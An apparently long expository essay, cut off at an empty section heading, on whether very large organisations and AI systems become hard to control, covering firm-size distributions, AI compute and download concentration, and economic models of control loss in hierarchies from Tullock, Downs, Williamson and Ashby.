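# Whether very large AI systems and organisations become hard for humans to control

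## What size and control mean, and how unequal sizes are

Most firms are small and a few are enormous. The same is true of cities, online platforms and, as far as anyone has measured, AI systems. Economists have long asked whether enormous firms are harder to control than others. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith doubted that anyone could govern a large company, because its managers look after other people's money, and he expected "negligence and profusion" to prevail. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means returned to the question for large American corporations, where ownership had separated from control. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, cite both works and add that the kind of company Smith dismissed has survived and prevailed, perhaps partly because corporate law and governance improved. People now ask the same question about companies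 that build AI, very large models, and programs that run in many copies at once.

### Control from inside and from outside

*Internal control* is the ability of those formally in charge of an entity to make it do what they intend. A restaurant manager has it if she tells her kitchen to stop frying in peanut oil and the cook on the late shift changes the oil. *External control* is the ability of owners, regulators, courts, customers or voters to constrain the entity. A health inspector who can close the kitchen has it, and diners who can eat elsewhere have a weaker form of it. One kind can exist without the other. An army may do exactly what its general orders while ignoring the parliament that funds it, and a firm whose staff mostly ignore head office may still have to shut when a court orders it.

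Economists call the manager the *principal* and the cook the *agent*: the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. In a larger restaurant, the manager might put a head chef between herself and the cooks, which adds a *layer*, or level of the hierarchy. If eight cooks answer to the head chef, his *span of control* is eight. The head chef may fail to pass on some of what the manager wants, because he misheard her or because he prefers peanut oil. *Control loss* is the part of a leader's intention that is lost as it passes through other people or agents. The head chef also knows things the manager cannot see, such as how many cooks a quiet Tuesday really needs. If he uses that knowledge to keep his shifts overstaffed, he gets an *agency rent*, the extra gain an agent makes because the principal cannot see all that it knows and does. *Oversight*, which means watching what an entity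 does and correcting it, is one means of control, and choosing whom to hire is another.

Writers on AI also use "agent" more narrowly, to mean a program, usually built on a language model, that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. An *AI organisation* is a group of such agents that have different roles, communicate with each other and work towards one goal. An AI agent is normally also an agent in the economists' sense, with its user or developer as the principal.

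### Large in what respect

*Size* needs a stated measure. Firms are usually measured by staff, sales, profit or assets. For a platform, where other people publish or trade, the number of users or downloads is more informative than the number of staff. An AI model can be measured by its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or by its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). After release, it can also be measured by its users or downloads, or by how many copies or agents are running at once. People use "large" to mean four different things: many people, much money, a large model, or many copies or agents at work.

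A model or company can be huge on one measure and modest on another. Kimi K2, an openly released model, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. A model's popularity on that site also depends on the measure. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between a model's monthly downloads and its total likes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies for their computing power. Both would therefore rank near the top of a list of firms ordered by the models they train, but far down one ordered by the chips they own.

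### Heavy tails and Zipf's law

No adult is ten times as tall as another, but one firm may have a hundred thousand times the staff of the firm next door. A spread of sizes is *heavy-tailed* when a few very large members hold much of the total. The standard formula for such a tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the share of members larger than some size s falls as a power of s:

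P(S > s) = k / s^ζ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how unequal the sizes are. A lower ζ means a fatter tail, with more very large members. *Zipf's law* is the case ζ = 1, in which the share of members larger than s is proportional to 1/s, so doubling s halves the share. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2008) gives an equivalent form of the law, in which the member ranked n has a size proportional to 1/n. The second is then half as large as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as large. American cities come close to this. A plot of log rank against log population for 135 metropolitan areas in 1991 is very nearly a straight line, with a slope of −1.005.

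In *Inequality Math*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson put Zipf's law in terms of people. Each doubling of city size contains the same number of people, so cities of 100,000 to 200,000 inhabitants hold as many people in total as cities of one to two million. In another post he found the same pattern among nations, and he gave rough sizes below which it no longer holds, three million people for nations, three thousand for towns and three for firms. Hanson also thinks that the number of firms fell much more steeply with size before the industrial revolution, since large firms hardly existed then. A reader objected that there were far fewer firms of any size, and that even an exact Zipf law produces no very large firms when there are few firms overall. The objection seems right, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart without counts of the old firms.

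The share of the largest firms depends heavily on the exponent. Among 5.5 million firms, about the number in the United States in 1997, the largest 1% would hold 71% of the total size under an exact Zipf law, which has an exponent of 1, but 10% with an exponent of 2. Under the exact law, the firm ranked n is 1/n the size of the largest. All the firms together are then about 16.1 times the size of the largest, and the top 55,000 account for about 11.5 of that. With an exponent of 2, the firm ranked n is 1/√n the size of the largest, so the total is about 4,689 times the largest firm and the top 55,000 account for 468.

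| Share of the total held by | Exponent 1 (Zipf) | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the largest firm | 6.2% | 0.02% |
| the largest 10 | 18% | 0.1% |
| the largest 1,000 | 47% | 1.3% |
| the largest 55,000 (1%) | 71% | 10% |

The usual explanation for such tails is random growth in proportion to size. Suppose that each year every firm, whatever its size, either doubles with probability one third or halves with probability two thirds. Its expected size then stays the same, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. Suppose also that no firm can shrink below one employee. The possible sizes are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the distribution settles down once as many firms move up from each size to the next as move back down. Because a firm is twice as likely to halve as to double, each size must end up with half as many firms as the size below it, which is Zipf's law. In Gabaix's general result, the exponent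 of the tail is the ζ that solves E[γ^ζ] = 1, where γ is the random factor by which a firm's size, relative to the average, changes in a year. When relative size neither grows nor shrinks on average, the solution is 1. Some friction, such as a minimum size or a small death rate, is essential. Without it, sizes would follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of size) that keeps widening. The mechanism does not require the largest firms to be run better or worse than the others.

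### Counting American firms

Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, tested Zipf's law on census counts of all 5.5 million US firms in 1997. Earlier work had relied on the just under 11,000 publicly traded companies. Axtell sorted the firms into size classes, with limits that tripled from one class to the next. The class from 1,094 to 3,280 employees contained 4,909 firms, and the next three contained 1,657, 610 and 178. Each class therefore had roughly a third as many firms as the one below it, as Zipf's law predicts. Only six firms had more than 265,720 employees. A straight line fitted to the logarithms had a slope of −1.008 by employees and −1.039 by revenue. Adding 15.5 million businesses with no employees changed the slope by employees only to −0.963.

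Many economists built Zipf's law into their models because of this result, but later work has challenged it. *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023) used confidential Census Bureau records and concluded that other curves describe American firms better, even far up the tail. Their earlier working paper, *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (2018), traces the disagreement to the method rather than the data. Repeating Axtell's procedure gave an exponent of 1.057, almost the same as his 1.059. But that procedure fits a line through thirteen grouped points, a test that distributions other than a power law can also pass. Kondo and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed sizes most probable. A true power law gives the same exponent whatever the minimum firm size, but their estimate was about 0.6 for all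 firms, 0.97 for firms with at least 5 employees, 1.12 from 50, 1.01 from 1,000 and 1.23 from 10,000. The lognormal fit better than the power law at most cutoffs, though not between about 25 and 200 employees.

For the question of control, the share of workers in the biggest firms matters more than which curve fits best. Firms with 10,000 or more employees had 24.7% of all employment in 1997. In Kondo and colleagues' simulations, a power law with Axtell's exponent gives these firms 36.6%. The lognormal gives them only 0.2%, although it fits the number of firms well. The closest result, 15.6%, came from a convolution, here the product of a lognormal quantity and a power-law one. The tail is certainly heavy, but it is lighter at the very top than Zipf's law predicts, and none of the formulas Kondo and colleagues tried gets the top quite right.

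### A century of growth without more staff

Sizes have also grown more unequal, on some measures. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, showed this for the United States, and Ma and colleagues have since collected tax and census statistics from ten other advanced market economies. In the 1950s the top 1% of firms by sales typically made about 50% of all sales in their country. By the 2010s they made about 80%. The top 1% by equity capital went from around 40% in the early 1900s to over 70%. Employment did something else: the largest 1% of firms by number of employees had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), charts four of the countries, with these approximate values:

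| Country | Sales share of the top 1% by sales | Employment share of the top 1% by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 50% (1960s) to 87% (2020) | 40% (1930s) to 47% (2020) |
| United States | 60% (1960s) to 80% (2020) | between 50% and 60% (1980–2020) |
| France | 60% (1950s) to 75% (2000) | 65% (1970) to 55% (2020) |
| Germany | 50% (1930s) to 73% (latest) | 50% (1930) to 48% (1980) |

The two columns rank firms separately, so the 1% with the most sales need not be the 1% with the most staff. But if no 1% of firms employs more than about half of all workers, the firms that now make 80% of sales must sell at least four times as much per worker as all other firms. In the 1950s, the top 1% by sales made 50% of sales, so by the same calculation, they need only have sold as much per worker as the rest.

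Ma and colleagues think automation is the most likely cause. Machines became cheaper, and large firms were more willing to pay the fixed cost of installing them. Retail and wholesale trade, the exception, fit this explanation because firms there have found less to automate, and employment concentrated almost as much as sales did. Rising markups and outsourcing do not fully explain the evidence, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The brief also cautions against using the figures to measure market power, since a concentrated industry can be fiercely competitive.

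The difference between staff and sales bears directly on control. Layers depend on staff. With a span of ten, a thousand workers need three layers of superiors above them, and a firm that doubles its sales by buying machines needs no more than it had. If control leaks away through layers, the rise of the giants has cost less of it than the sales figures suggest. If the trouble comes from money, or from the number of people who depend on one supplier, it may have cost more. The choice open to customers also depends on narrower markets than the whole economy, and there sizes are often more unequal still. Overcoming Bias cites estimates for brands of food and sporting goods in which 83% of the product categories had exponents below one, meaning that a few firms held most of each market. (Hanson expects concentration to go further in a future economy of digital minds.)

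### The sizes of AI systems

The evidence for AI is thin and covers different things. The best figures on training compute come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models. The largest of these in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with at least a tenth as much compute accounted for about 90% of the year's total, and those with between a hundredth and a tenth accounted for 8.6%. Under Zipf's law each tenfold band would hold the same amount, so training compute looks far more concentrated in the largest models than the law predicts. The comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch lists a model only if it is, for example, highly cited, expensive or widely used, which excludes most small models. Kumar and Manning find it unclear which standard distribution fits, if any. The largest model's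 share of the year's training compute also varies, from 46% in 2020 to 15% in 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its newsletter rounds this to about two-thirds. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. These figures are for whole companies, so they do not show how compute is distributed across individual data centres. They also measure ownership rather than use, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading developers do not own the chips they run on. In September 2026 the institute began to publish estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. Five companies are too few to show a distribution, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

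The largest counts available are of model downloads. Wu and colleagues found 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and whose files were not very small, only 7% had two or more likes. Estimates differ on how concentrated downloads are. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, made up 80% of downloads, far more than the roughly 43% they would have under an exact Zipf law. Longpre and colleagues used the site's internal logs from 2020 to 2025 and found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads, slightly less than the roughly 57% that the top 2,875 of the site's 1.88 million models would have under Zipf's law.

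Part of the gap probably comes from how the data were cleaned. Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day, because automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without really using them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes an error in the other direction, where a company that downloads a model once and then serves it to all its customers counts as a single download. Its comparison with other usage data nevertheless shows similar trends and a similar distribution. A larger problem is that these counts exclude closed models, which users reach only through the developer's own service. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work that puts closed models at 80% of usage. There seems to be no comparable census of users or running agents, the measures closest to what people ordinarily mean by a large AI system.

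AI systems are very unequal in size, but nobody has shown that their sizes follow Zipf's law or any other particular formula. In 2025 the average model downloaded from Hugging Face had 20.8 billion parameters, while the median had 406 million. The average was about fifty times the median because a small number of very large models pulled it up. A gap like this is a sign of a heavy tail, whatever the exact curve.

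### What a heavy tail implies for control

These figures do not show that large entities are hard to control. A company with a tenth of a country's sales might be as obedient to its board and the law as a corner shop. The distribution of sizes determines only how much it would matter if large entities were hard to control. If control fails among the largest, the failures will not average out. Kondo and colleagues analyse independent random shocks to the growth of firms. When firm sizes have a finite variance, the resulting swings in the whole economy shrink with the square root of the number of firms, which for 5.5 million firms is a factor of more than 2,000. Under Zipf's law, they shrink only with the logarithm of that number, a factor of about 16. Mistakes and misconduct would follow the same pattern if they grow in proportion to the firm.

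The same inequality means an overseer has fewer entities to watch. By Ma and colleagues' count, the 1,000 largest American companies receive about half of all company revenue. For AI models, the number to watch depends heavily on the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of one tenth of the largest training run so far would catch some 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 30 public models had passed it by April 2025, and the forecast for the end of 2028 is between 103 and 306. A short list also helps only if it ranks entities by the kind of size that would cause the trouble. For example, the list of the five largest chip owners includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

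## The case that control is lost as layers are added

An organisation with more staff usually has more layers, and one of the oldest arguments about size is that the layers themselves make it hard to control. More control is lost as orders pass down the chain and reports pass back up, even if everyone is honest and works hard.

### Tullock and Downs on bureaucracies

In the 1960s two economists made versions of this argument about government offices. One was Gordon Tullock, who in *Bureaucracy*, which includes his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, disputed the common view of officials as objective, all-knowing servants of the public. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he argued that officials have good reason to carry out their supervisors' wishes, so opinions and ways of working in an office grow alike.

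Tullock also doubted that officials would want to pass on the truth. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, explains that an official's career depends on pleasing his superior, which gives him a reason not to report unwelcome facts. Its example is an intelligence service in which hundreds of thousands of people collect information and each level is supposed to pass up the best of it, until the President reads a two-page memo of what matters most. A government office also lacks the profit and loss figures that a company can use to check its managers, so its supervisors may end up promoting people for flattery or seniority.

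*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, "conservers" want to keep what they have, and others mix ambition with loyalty to a policy, an organisation or the nation. All of them distort the reports they send up and the orders they hand down, and under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level. A top official may then think things are going better at the bottom than they are, while the staff there do things largely unrelated to his goals. In 1966 Downs called this the Law of Diminishing Control: the larger an organisation, "the weaker is the control over its actions exercised by those at the top". He called the breakdown of orders on their way down "authority leakage" (quoted by Econlib). He published the theory at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

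Leaders have some defences against losing control. They can keep duplicate channels of information or go over the heads of the middle ranks, which looks wasteful but lets them check how far official reports have drifted from the facts. They can also hire people who already share the organisation's goals, which Downs thought cheaper and safer than trying to change people's deepest aims. Control from outside is harder, because an attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another. Downs gives the US General Accounting Office as an example. A loss of internal control also weakens external control, because a top official who knows that much of what his staff do makes no sense by the organisation's formal goals will go to great lengths to avoid a thorough investigation.

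### Williamson's model of the firm

Downs did not count General Motors as a bureaucracy, because car buyers judge its products. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) extended the argument to firms and expressed it mathematically. Martin Beckmann's 1960 model had found no limit to firm size. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, summarises his result as showing that the cost of managers rises roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, so a very large firm would pay no more for management per worker than a medium-sized one.

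Williamson added control loss, drawing on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or drawing from one to the next. In one series, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl ended up as a recognisable cat. Bartlett's subjects were often satisfied that they had left out only trifles. Williamson thought that adding a level to a firm causes the same kind of distortion, because information and orders pass through one more person. The top manager, already fully occupied, also has more to oversee, so she knows less about each part and gives it less detailed instructions. This loss occurs even if her subordinates share all her aims.

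Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model. Each superior has s subordinates, and the firm has n levels, counting both the top manager and the production workers, so there are N = s^(n−1) workers. Each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what his superior intends, with *a* between 0 and 1, and these fractions multiply from level to level. If a boss receives 90% of the top manager's instructions correctly and a worker receives 95% of those correctly from the boss, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the original instructions reach the worker correctly. If *a* is the same at every step, the share that reaches the workers is a^(n−1).

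Only work that serves the top manager's intention counts as output, so the firm produces (a·s)^(n−1) units. It sells each one at a price P and spends r per unit on things other than wages. A production worker earns w0, and each rank earns β times as much as the rank below, where β is more than 1. Revenue R minus cost C is then

R − C = P(a·s)^(n−1) − w0·s^n / (s − β) − r(a·s)^(n−1)

The middle term, the wage bill, grows in proportion to the workforce, much as Beckmann had found, because s^n is s times the number of workers. With a span of 7 and pay that rises by half at each rank, managers add about 27% to the workers' wages in a firm of almost any size. Higher pay for higher ranks therefore does not limit growth by itself. The limit comes from *a*, which makes output grow more slowly than the workforce, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

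The best number of levels, n*, is the one at which the derivative with respect to n is zero:

a^(n*−1) = [w0 / (P − r)] × [s / (s − β)] × [ln s / ln(a·s)]

The left-hand side is the share of what the people at the top intend that reaches the workers. The firm should keep growing until that share falls to the value on the right, which depends mainly on how a worker's wage compares with what he would bring in under perfect control.

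The most profitable size is extremely sensitive to the numbers chosen. Suppose again that the span is 7 and that pay rises by half at each rank, and let *a* be 0.9. If a worker costs half of what he would bring in under perfect control, the firm should stop growing when control falls to 67%, at about 1,500 workers. If he costs a third, it should keep growing until control falls to 45%, at 2.7 million workers. Raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.95 in the first case moves the best size from 1,500 to about ten million. The model shows that a limit can exist, but it is little help in locating it, and we need studies of real firms to find out whether they reach one. The limit is also only on profitable growth. A firm at its best size stops growing because another level would not increase profit, and its leader may still get half or two-thirds of what she wants.

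### How fast control falls with size

The same assumptions show how control depends on the number of staff. An order takes n − 1 steps to reach the workers, and because N = s^(n−1), the number of steps is ln N / ln s. The share of the top's intention that arrives is therefore

a^(ln N / ln s) = N^(ln a / ln s)

With s = 7 and *a* = 0.9, the exponent is −0.054. With s = 14 it is −0.040.

| Workers | Share that arrives, span 7 | Equivalent in fully directed workers, span 7 | Share that arrives, span 14 |
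|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 688 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 54% | 53,600 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 47% | 473,000 | 58% |

Control is lost slowly: with a span of 7, each doubling of the workforce removes less than 4% of the remaining control, and a firm that grows from a thousand workers to a million loses less than a third of the control it had. The total work directed from the top still grows, from the equivalent of 688 perfectly obedient workers to 473,000. An extra level would reduce that total only if a·s were below 1. With a span of 7, that would require subordinates to disregard more than six-sevenths of what their superiors want.

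Undirected work also grows, and faster than directed work. In the same firm, it rises from the equivalent of 312 workers to about 527,000, a nearly 1,700-fold increase, when staff grows a thousandfold. An owner who cares about profit would be content with the growth in directed work, but a regulator who cares about accidents or misconduct has more reason to look at the undirected work.

The result depends heavily on *a*, and 0.9 is only an illustration. If *a* were 0.7, control at 100,000 workers and a span of 7 would be 12%. The formula would also hold for a hierarchy of AI agents, with whatever *a* they turn out to have, because nothing in it is specific to people. A wider span removes levels, but a superior with fourteen subordinates has half as much time for each as a superior with seven. If this lowers *a* from 0.9 to less than about 0.867, the top has less control than before. The formula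 uses the number of staff rather than sales, so the largest firms' growing share of sales does not affect the result.

Work that nobody directs can still be useful. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a public bus company that nobody controls. Its buses still run because the drivers like driving, but they may run late or skip stops, and passengers may be treated well or badly depending on the driver's character. In Williamson's model, this service would count as zero output.

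In 1980, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed that control loss compounds across layers. They argued that effective monitoring can correct errors, and in their model a firm can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. That is true of Bartlett's game, in which each player sees only the previous player's drawing, but a firm's top manager can send the same written order to everyone or visit the shop floor herself. One visit may correct the errors of several levels at once, which is the purpose of the by-pass channels Downs recommended. Written orders still need interpreting, so some loss remains, but it need not grow with every layer.

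### Whether surprise inspections remove the limit

Williamson's basic model takes *a* as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, treat it as the effort employees choose to make, given how the firm pays and supervises them. In their model, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the size of the firm if employees cannot tell when someone is watching, but control loss may limit it if they can.

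Suppose inspections follow a timetable and people work only while someone watches them. A foreman whose manager watches him for 90% of the shift will supervise only during that time. If he watches his workers for 90% of that time, they work for 81% of the shift. With one more layer they work for 73%, the same compounding that Williamson described. If inspections come without warning, people can't save their effort for them, and a good wage with a real chance of losing it can keep a worker busy for the whole shift. The same applies to the foreman and the manager above him, so adding layers no longer reduces the time worked.

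Most later models support the same conclusion. According to Goubko and Mishin, Yingyi Qian found in 1994 that profit keeps rising with size in a firm whose managers both supervise and produce. In their own model, growth has a limit if a certain exponent is greater than 1, and may have none if it is smaller. The same exponent describes how steeply a manager's pay rises with the size of his unit, and empirical estimates they cite range from 0.2 to 0.4. On that evidence, the model gives little reason to expect a limit.

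Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that economists in this tradition confuse control with effort, since a worker can try his hardest at the wrong task. They also hold that Camacho and White refuted the mathematics of Calvo and Wellisz in 1981. Even if the mathematics is right, the threat of a surprise inspection deters only shirking. It does not help a worker who has misunderstood his orders, although the inspection itself may reveal the mistake. Calvo and Wellisz therefore answer the part of the argument that rests on self-interest, which is a large part of what Tullock and Downs had in mind, but not the part that rests on messages being distorted as they are passed on, as Bartlett's owl was.

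### Dividing the firm

Williamson himself came to believe that large firms had found a way to avoid much of the problem. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he credits the historian Alfred Chandler, whose *Strategy and Structure* recorded how American corporations changed from a single hierarchy, organised by function, to a set of divisions. In the older form, growth overloaded top managers, and department heads pursued their own goals at the expense of the firm's. Du Pont and Alfred Sloan of General Motors set up divisions by product, brand or region, each of which ran its own daily business. A general office with its own advisers and financial staff monitored the divisions, moved money to the ones that used it best, and made long-term plans.

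This arrangement has a general office that supervises the divisions, whereas a holding company has divisions but little ability to supervise them. Williamson compared the divisional firm to a miniature capital market. He began his career sharing Berle and Means's worry that managers would not serve the shareholders. He was slow to accept that a change inside the firm might have eased that worry more than regulation had, but the evidence largely persuaded him in the end.

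The improvement cannot come mainly from the shape of the hierarchy. Suppose the firm with 100,000 workers, a span of 7 and *a* = 0.9 is split into twenty divisions of 5,000, with a general office large enough to deal with all twenty heads. Then 63% of a division head's intention reaches the workers, and 57% of the top manager's does, compared with 54% before the split. If division helps much more than that, it is because the top manager asks for less. A budget and a profit target are short enough to pass down the hierarchy intact, and the results are fairly easy to check. *Control in Large Organizations* defines control as the choice of rules for an organisation's members and of means to enforce them, which fits this well. It discusses the merits and drawbacks of prices as one such means, especially under uncertainty.

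A general office that steers by financial results controls little else. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone in the 1980s that one of them came across. The local government had failed to provide transport, so the foreign experts ran out of useful work after a few months, but they were still there two or three years later. The budget was probably in perfect order, and spending continued until the money ran out. At the oil company BP in the 2000s, accountants had no reservations about the annual report, but management knew too little about the safety of its operations. Disasters at its Texas refinery and the Deepwater Horizon rig followed. An organisation can therefore be under tight financial control and still be out of control in other respects. Steering by financial results works even less well for the government offices that Downs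 studied, because they have no profit figure to report.

### A simulation in which every hierarchy fails

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go much further than Williamson, concluding that every organisation, with or without a hierarchy, must eventually become uncontrollable and cannot recover. They call an organisation uncontrollable when the boss knows too little to find out what is wrong and so cannot fix it. Their evidence is a simulation of one boss and one worker, who are both honest and want the same thing.

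In each round the boss gives orders and asks for information, and the quality of her questions is limited by what she already knows. The quality of the worker's answer equals the quality of her question raised to the power 1.2, minus some random garbling, plus a small fixed amount of information that she gets whatever she asks. The answer loses a little more on its way to her, and she starts the next round with what is left. Of ten runs of 100 rounds each, eight ended in a sudden and permanent collapse of control. Control stayed high in the other two but also collapsed when they ran for longer.

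The exponent of 1.2 causes the collapse. In an earlier version, the quality of the answer was proportional to the quality of the question, and control fluctuated but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought this unrealistic and changed the equation, citing experiments by Bartlett and others as evidence that people distort a message more when it seems less realistic to them. Such experiments may justify a curve, but they do not establish its exponent, and any exponent above 1 shrinks a number between 0 and 1. A boss who knows 90% of what she needs gets back 88%, then 87%, then 84%, even if nobody garbles anything.

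The fixed amount of extra information matters just as much. The published program sets it at 0.3% of what the boss needs, and garbling never removes more than 2% of a message. If she received 5% instead, her information could never fall below 98%. Starting from 98%, the exponent lowers the worker's answer to 97.6%, and the worst possible garbling lowers it to 95.7%. The extra 5% brings the total back to 100%, and the worst garbling on the way back leaves her at 98% again. It seems reasonable to expect 5% from accounts, auditors, customer complaints and an occasional walk around the building. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that more sources of information would only postpone the collapse, but in their equations a modest amount of extra information prevents it.

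The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that errors cause more errors while almost nothing from outside corrects them. Imperfect communication alone does not lead to a collapse, since communication was also imperfect in the version without one. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call the model a gross simplification that proves nothing, and they admit that nobody can directly falsify a claim about what happens in the long run.

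The simulation also cannot show the effect of size, because it contains only two people. One could add size by joining several pairs into a chain. If each pair has an 80% chance of collapse within 100 periods, and the pairs fail independently, a chain of six pairs has less than one chance in 10,000 of surviving intact. The model does not fix the length of a period. If a period is a week, almost every large company should lose control of its workforce within two years, which plainly does not happen. If a period is a year, the collapse may take a century, long after everyone in the chain has retired.

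## The case that complexity, not size, defeats oversight

Several writers on systems, organisations and accidents think an entity becomes hard to oversee when many different things can happen in it and its parts depend closely on one another. A company with 5,000 window cleaners may be easier to run than a hospital with 500 staff. The cleaners do much the same work every day, and a mistake at one building has no effect on the next. In the hospital, a late blood test can delay an operation, which keeps a bed occupied and leaves someone waiting in the emergency department. These writers disagree with Williamson's model, in which control shrinks by the same fraction at every layer. Under that model, the hospital would be easier to control because it has fewer layers.

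### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The mathematical core of this view comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator, which is anything meant to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or a manager. The regulator detects each disturbance and selects a response. The disturbance and response together determine the outcome, as a row and a column determine a cell in a table. *Variety* is the number of possible disturbances, responses or outcomes.

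Ashby gives the example of a press photographer who wants all his negatives to come out alike. Suppose he meets 64 different conditions of light and distance, his camera has 8 settings, and any one setting gives a different exposure in each condition. Two conditions can then produce the same exposure only if he uses a different setting for each. At most 8 conditions can therefore share an exposure, so the 64 conditions produce at least 64 / 8 = 8 different exposures. To get fewer, he would need a camera with more settings.

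Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the number of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

In base-2 logarithms, the law gives the photographer a minimum of 6 − 3 = 3, which is 2^3 = 8 exposures. A poor photographer will get more.

The law assumes that one response never gives the same result for two disturbances, which is often false. If a setting gives the same exposure in up to k conditions, the minimum falls to 64 / (8k), which is 2 when k is 4. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, objects to the popular slogan "only variety can destroy variety" with the example of a bacterium. The bacterium can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment. This refutes the slogan but not the theorem, because Ashby's extended formula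 includes k. An overseer can manage with few responses if each works against many problems. For example, a health inspector can close a kitchen because of mice, a broken fridge or a feverish cook.

Ashby thought very large systems are hard to regulate because of their variety, though people blame their size. "Largeness in itself is not the source" of the difficulty, he wrote. Size and variety tend to rise together, since each extra part may start in an unknown state and have disturbances of its own. A regulator's capacity sets an absolute limit on how much variety it can handle. An economist with fixed capacity, for example, can choose which of an economy's troubles to work on, but beyond a certain point no amount of cleverness will let him deal with more of them.

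Ashby applied the law to dictators too. By his reckoning, Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". He thought the claim's chief virtue was that it was exact, and he left it to be tested in the future. It does not conflict with Williamson's model, in which the head of a firm with a million workers can direct the equivalent of 473,000 of them, because the two figures measure different things. A dictator can send a million men east with one order, but he cannot decide for each of them what to do about a blocked road.

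A regulator with too little variety can accept worse results, acquire more capacity, or discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to. Ashby put most of his hope in discovering such constraints on the disturbances. For example, a cold draught, a patch of sunlight or a cold flask might disturb the temperature of a heated water bath. A series of 400 such events has 3^400 possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, yet a machine with three responses can handle them all because it takes the events one at a time. Much of the work in a large organisation is repetitive in the same way.

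### Coordination through one person

*Complexity Rising* (Bar-Yam, 2002) makes a related argument about hierarchies, measuring complexity by the number of independent behaviours a system shows at a given scale. In a strict hierarchy, people coordinate only through their superiors. If a buyer in one division needs something from an engineer in another, the request goes up to the lowest boss they share and back down to the engineer. The person at the top must therefore handle all coordination between the major divisions, so that coordination cannot be more complex than one person can manage.

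In this account, a hierarchy lets one person direct work on a larger scale, but not work of greater complexity. A Roman legion was huge, but one commander could direct it because the soldiers all did the same few simple things. A Model T factory demanded more of its managers, since each worker's task was different and had to fit with the others. Adding managers, so that each has fewer subordinates, helps until the links between the largest divisions become too complex for one person.

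Real organisations get round this limit because their staff also deal with one another directly. Bar-Yam's example is the food supply of a large city, where thousands of restaurants and shops buy what they need from many suppliers and nobody is in charge. This arrangement leaves the top with less control, so a mayor who wanted the city to eat less meat would have no one to give the order to. Bar-Yam thinks something similar has happened in modern companies, where top managers have turned from controlling production to controlling finances.

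It is hard to say when an organisation reaches Bar-Yam's limit. His upper bound for what one person can communicate to another is the data in a film of an entire life, about a million CD-ROMs, which nobody could use to judge a particular company. A manager can also remove the need for coordination by settling a matter once. If she decides that all the firm's products will use the same plug, its divisions no longer have to consult her about plugs.

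### Graicunas's count of relationships

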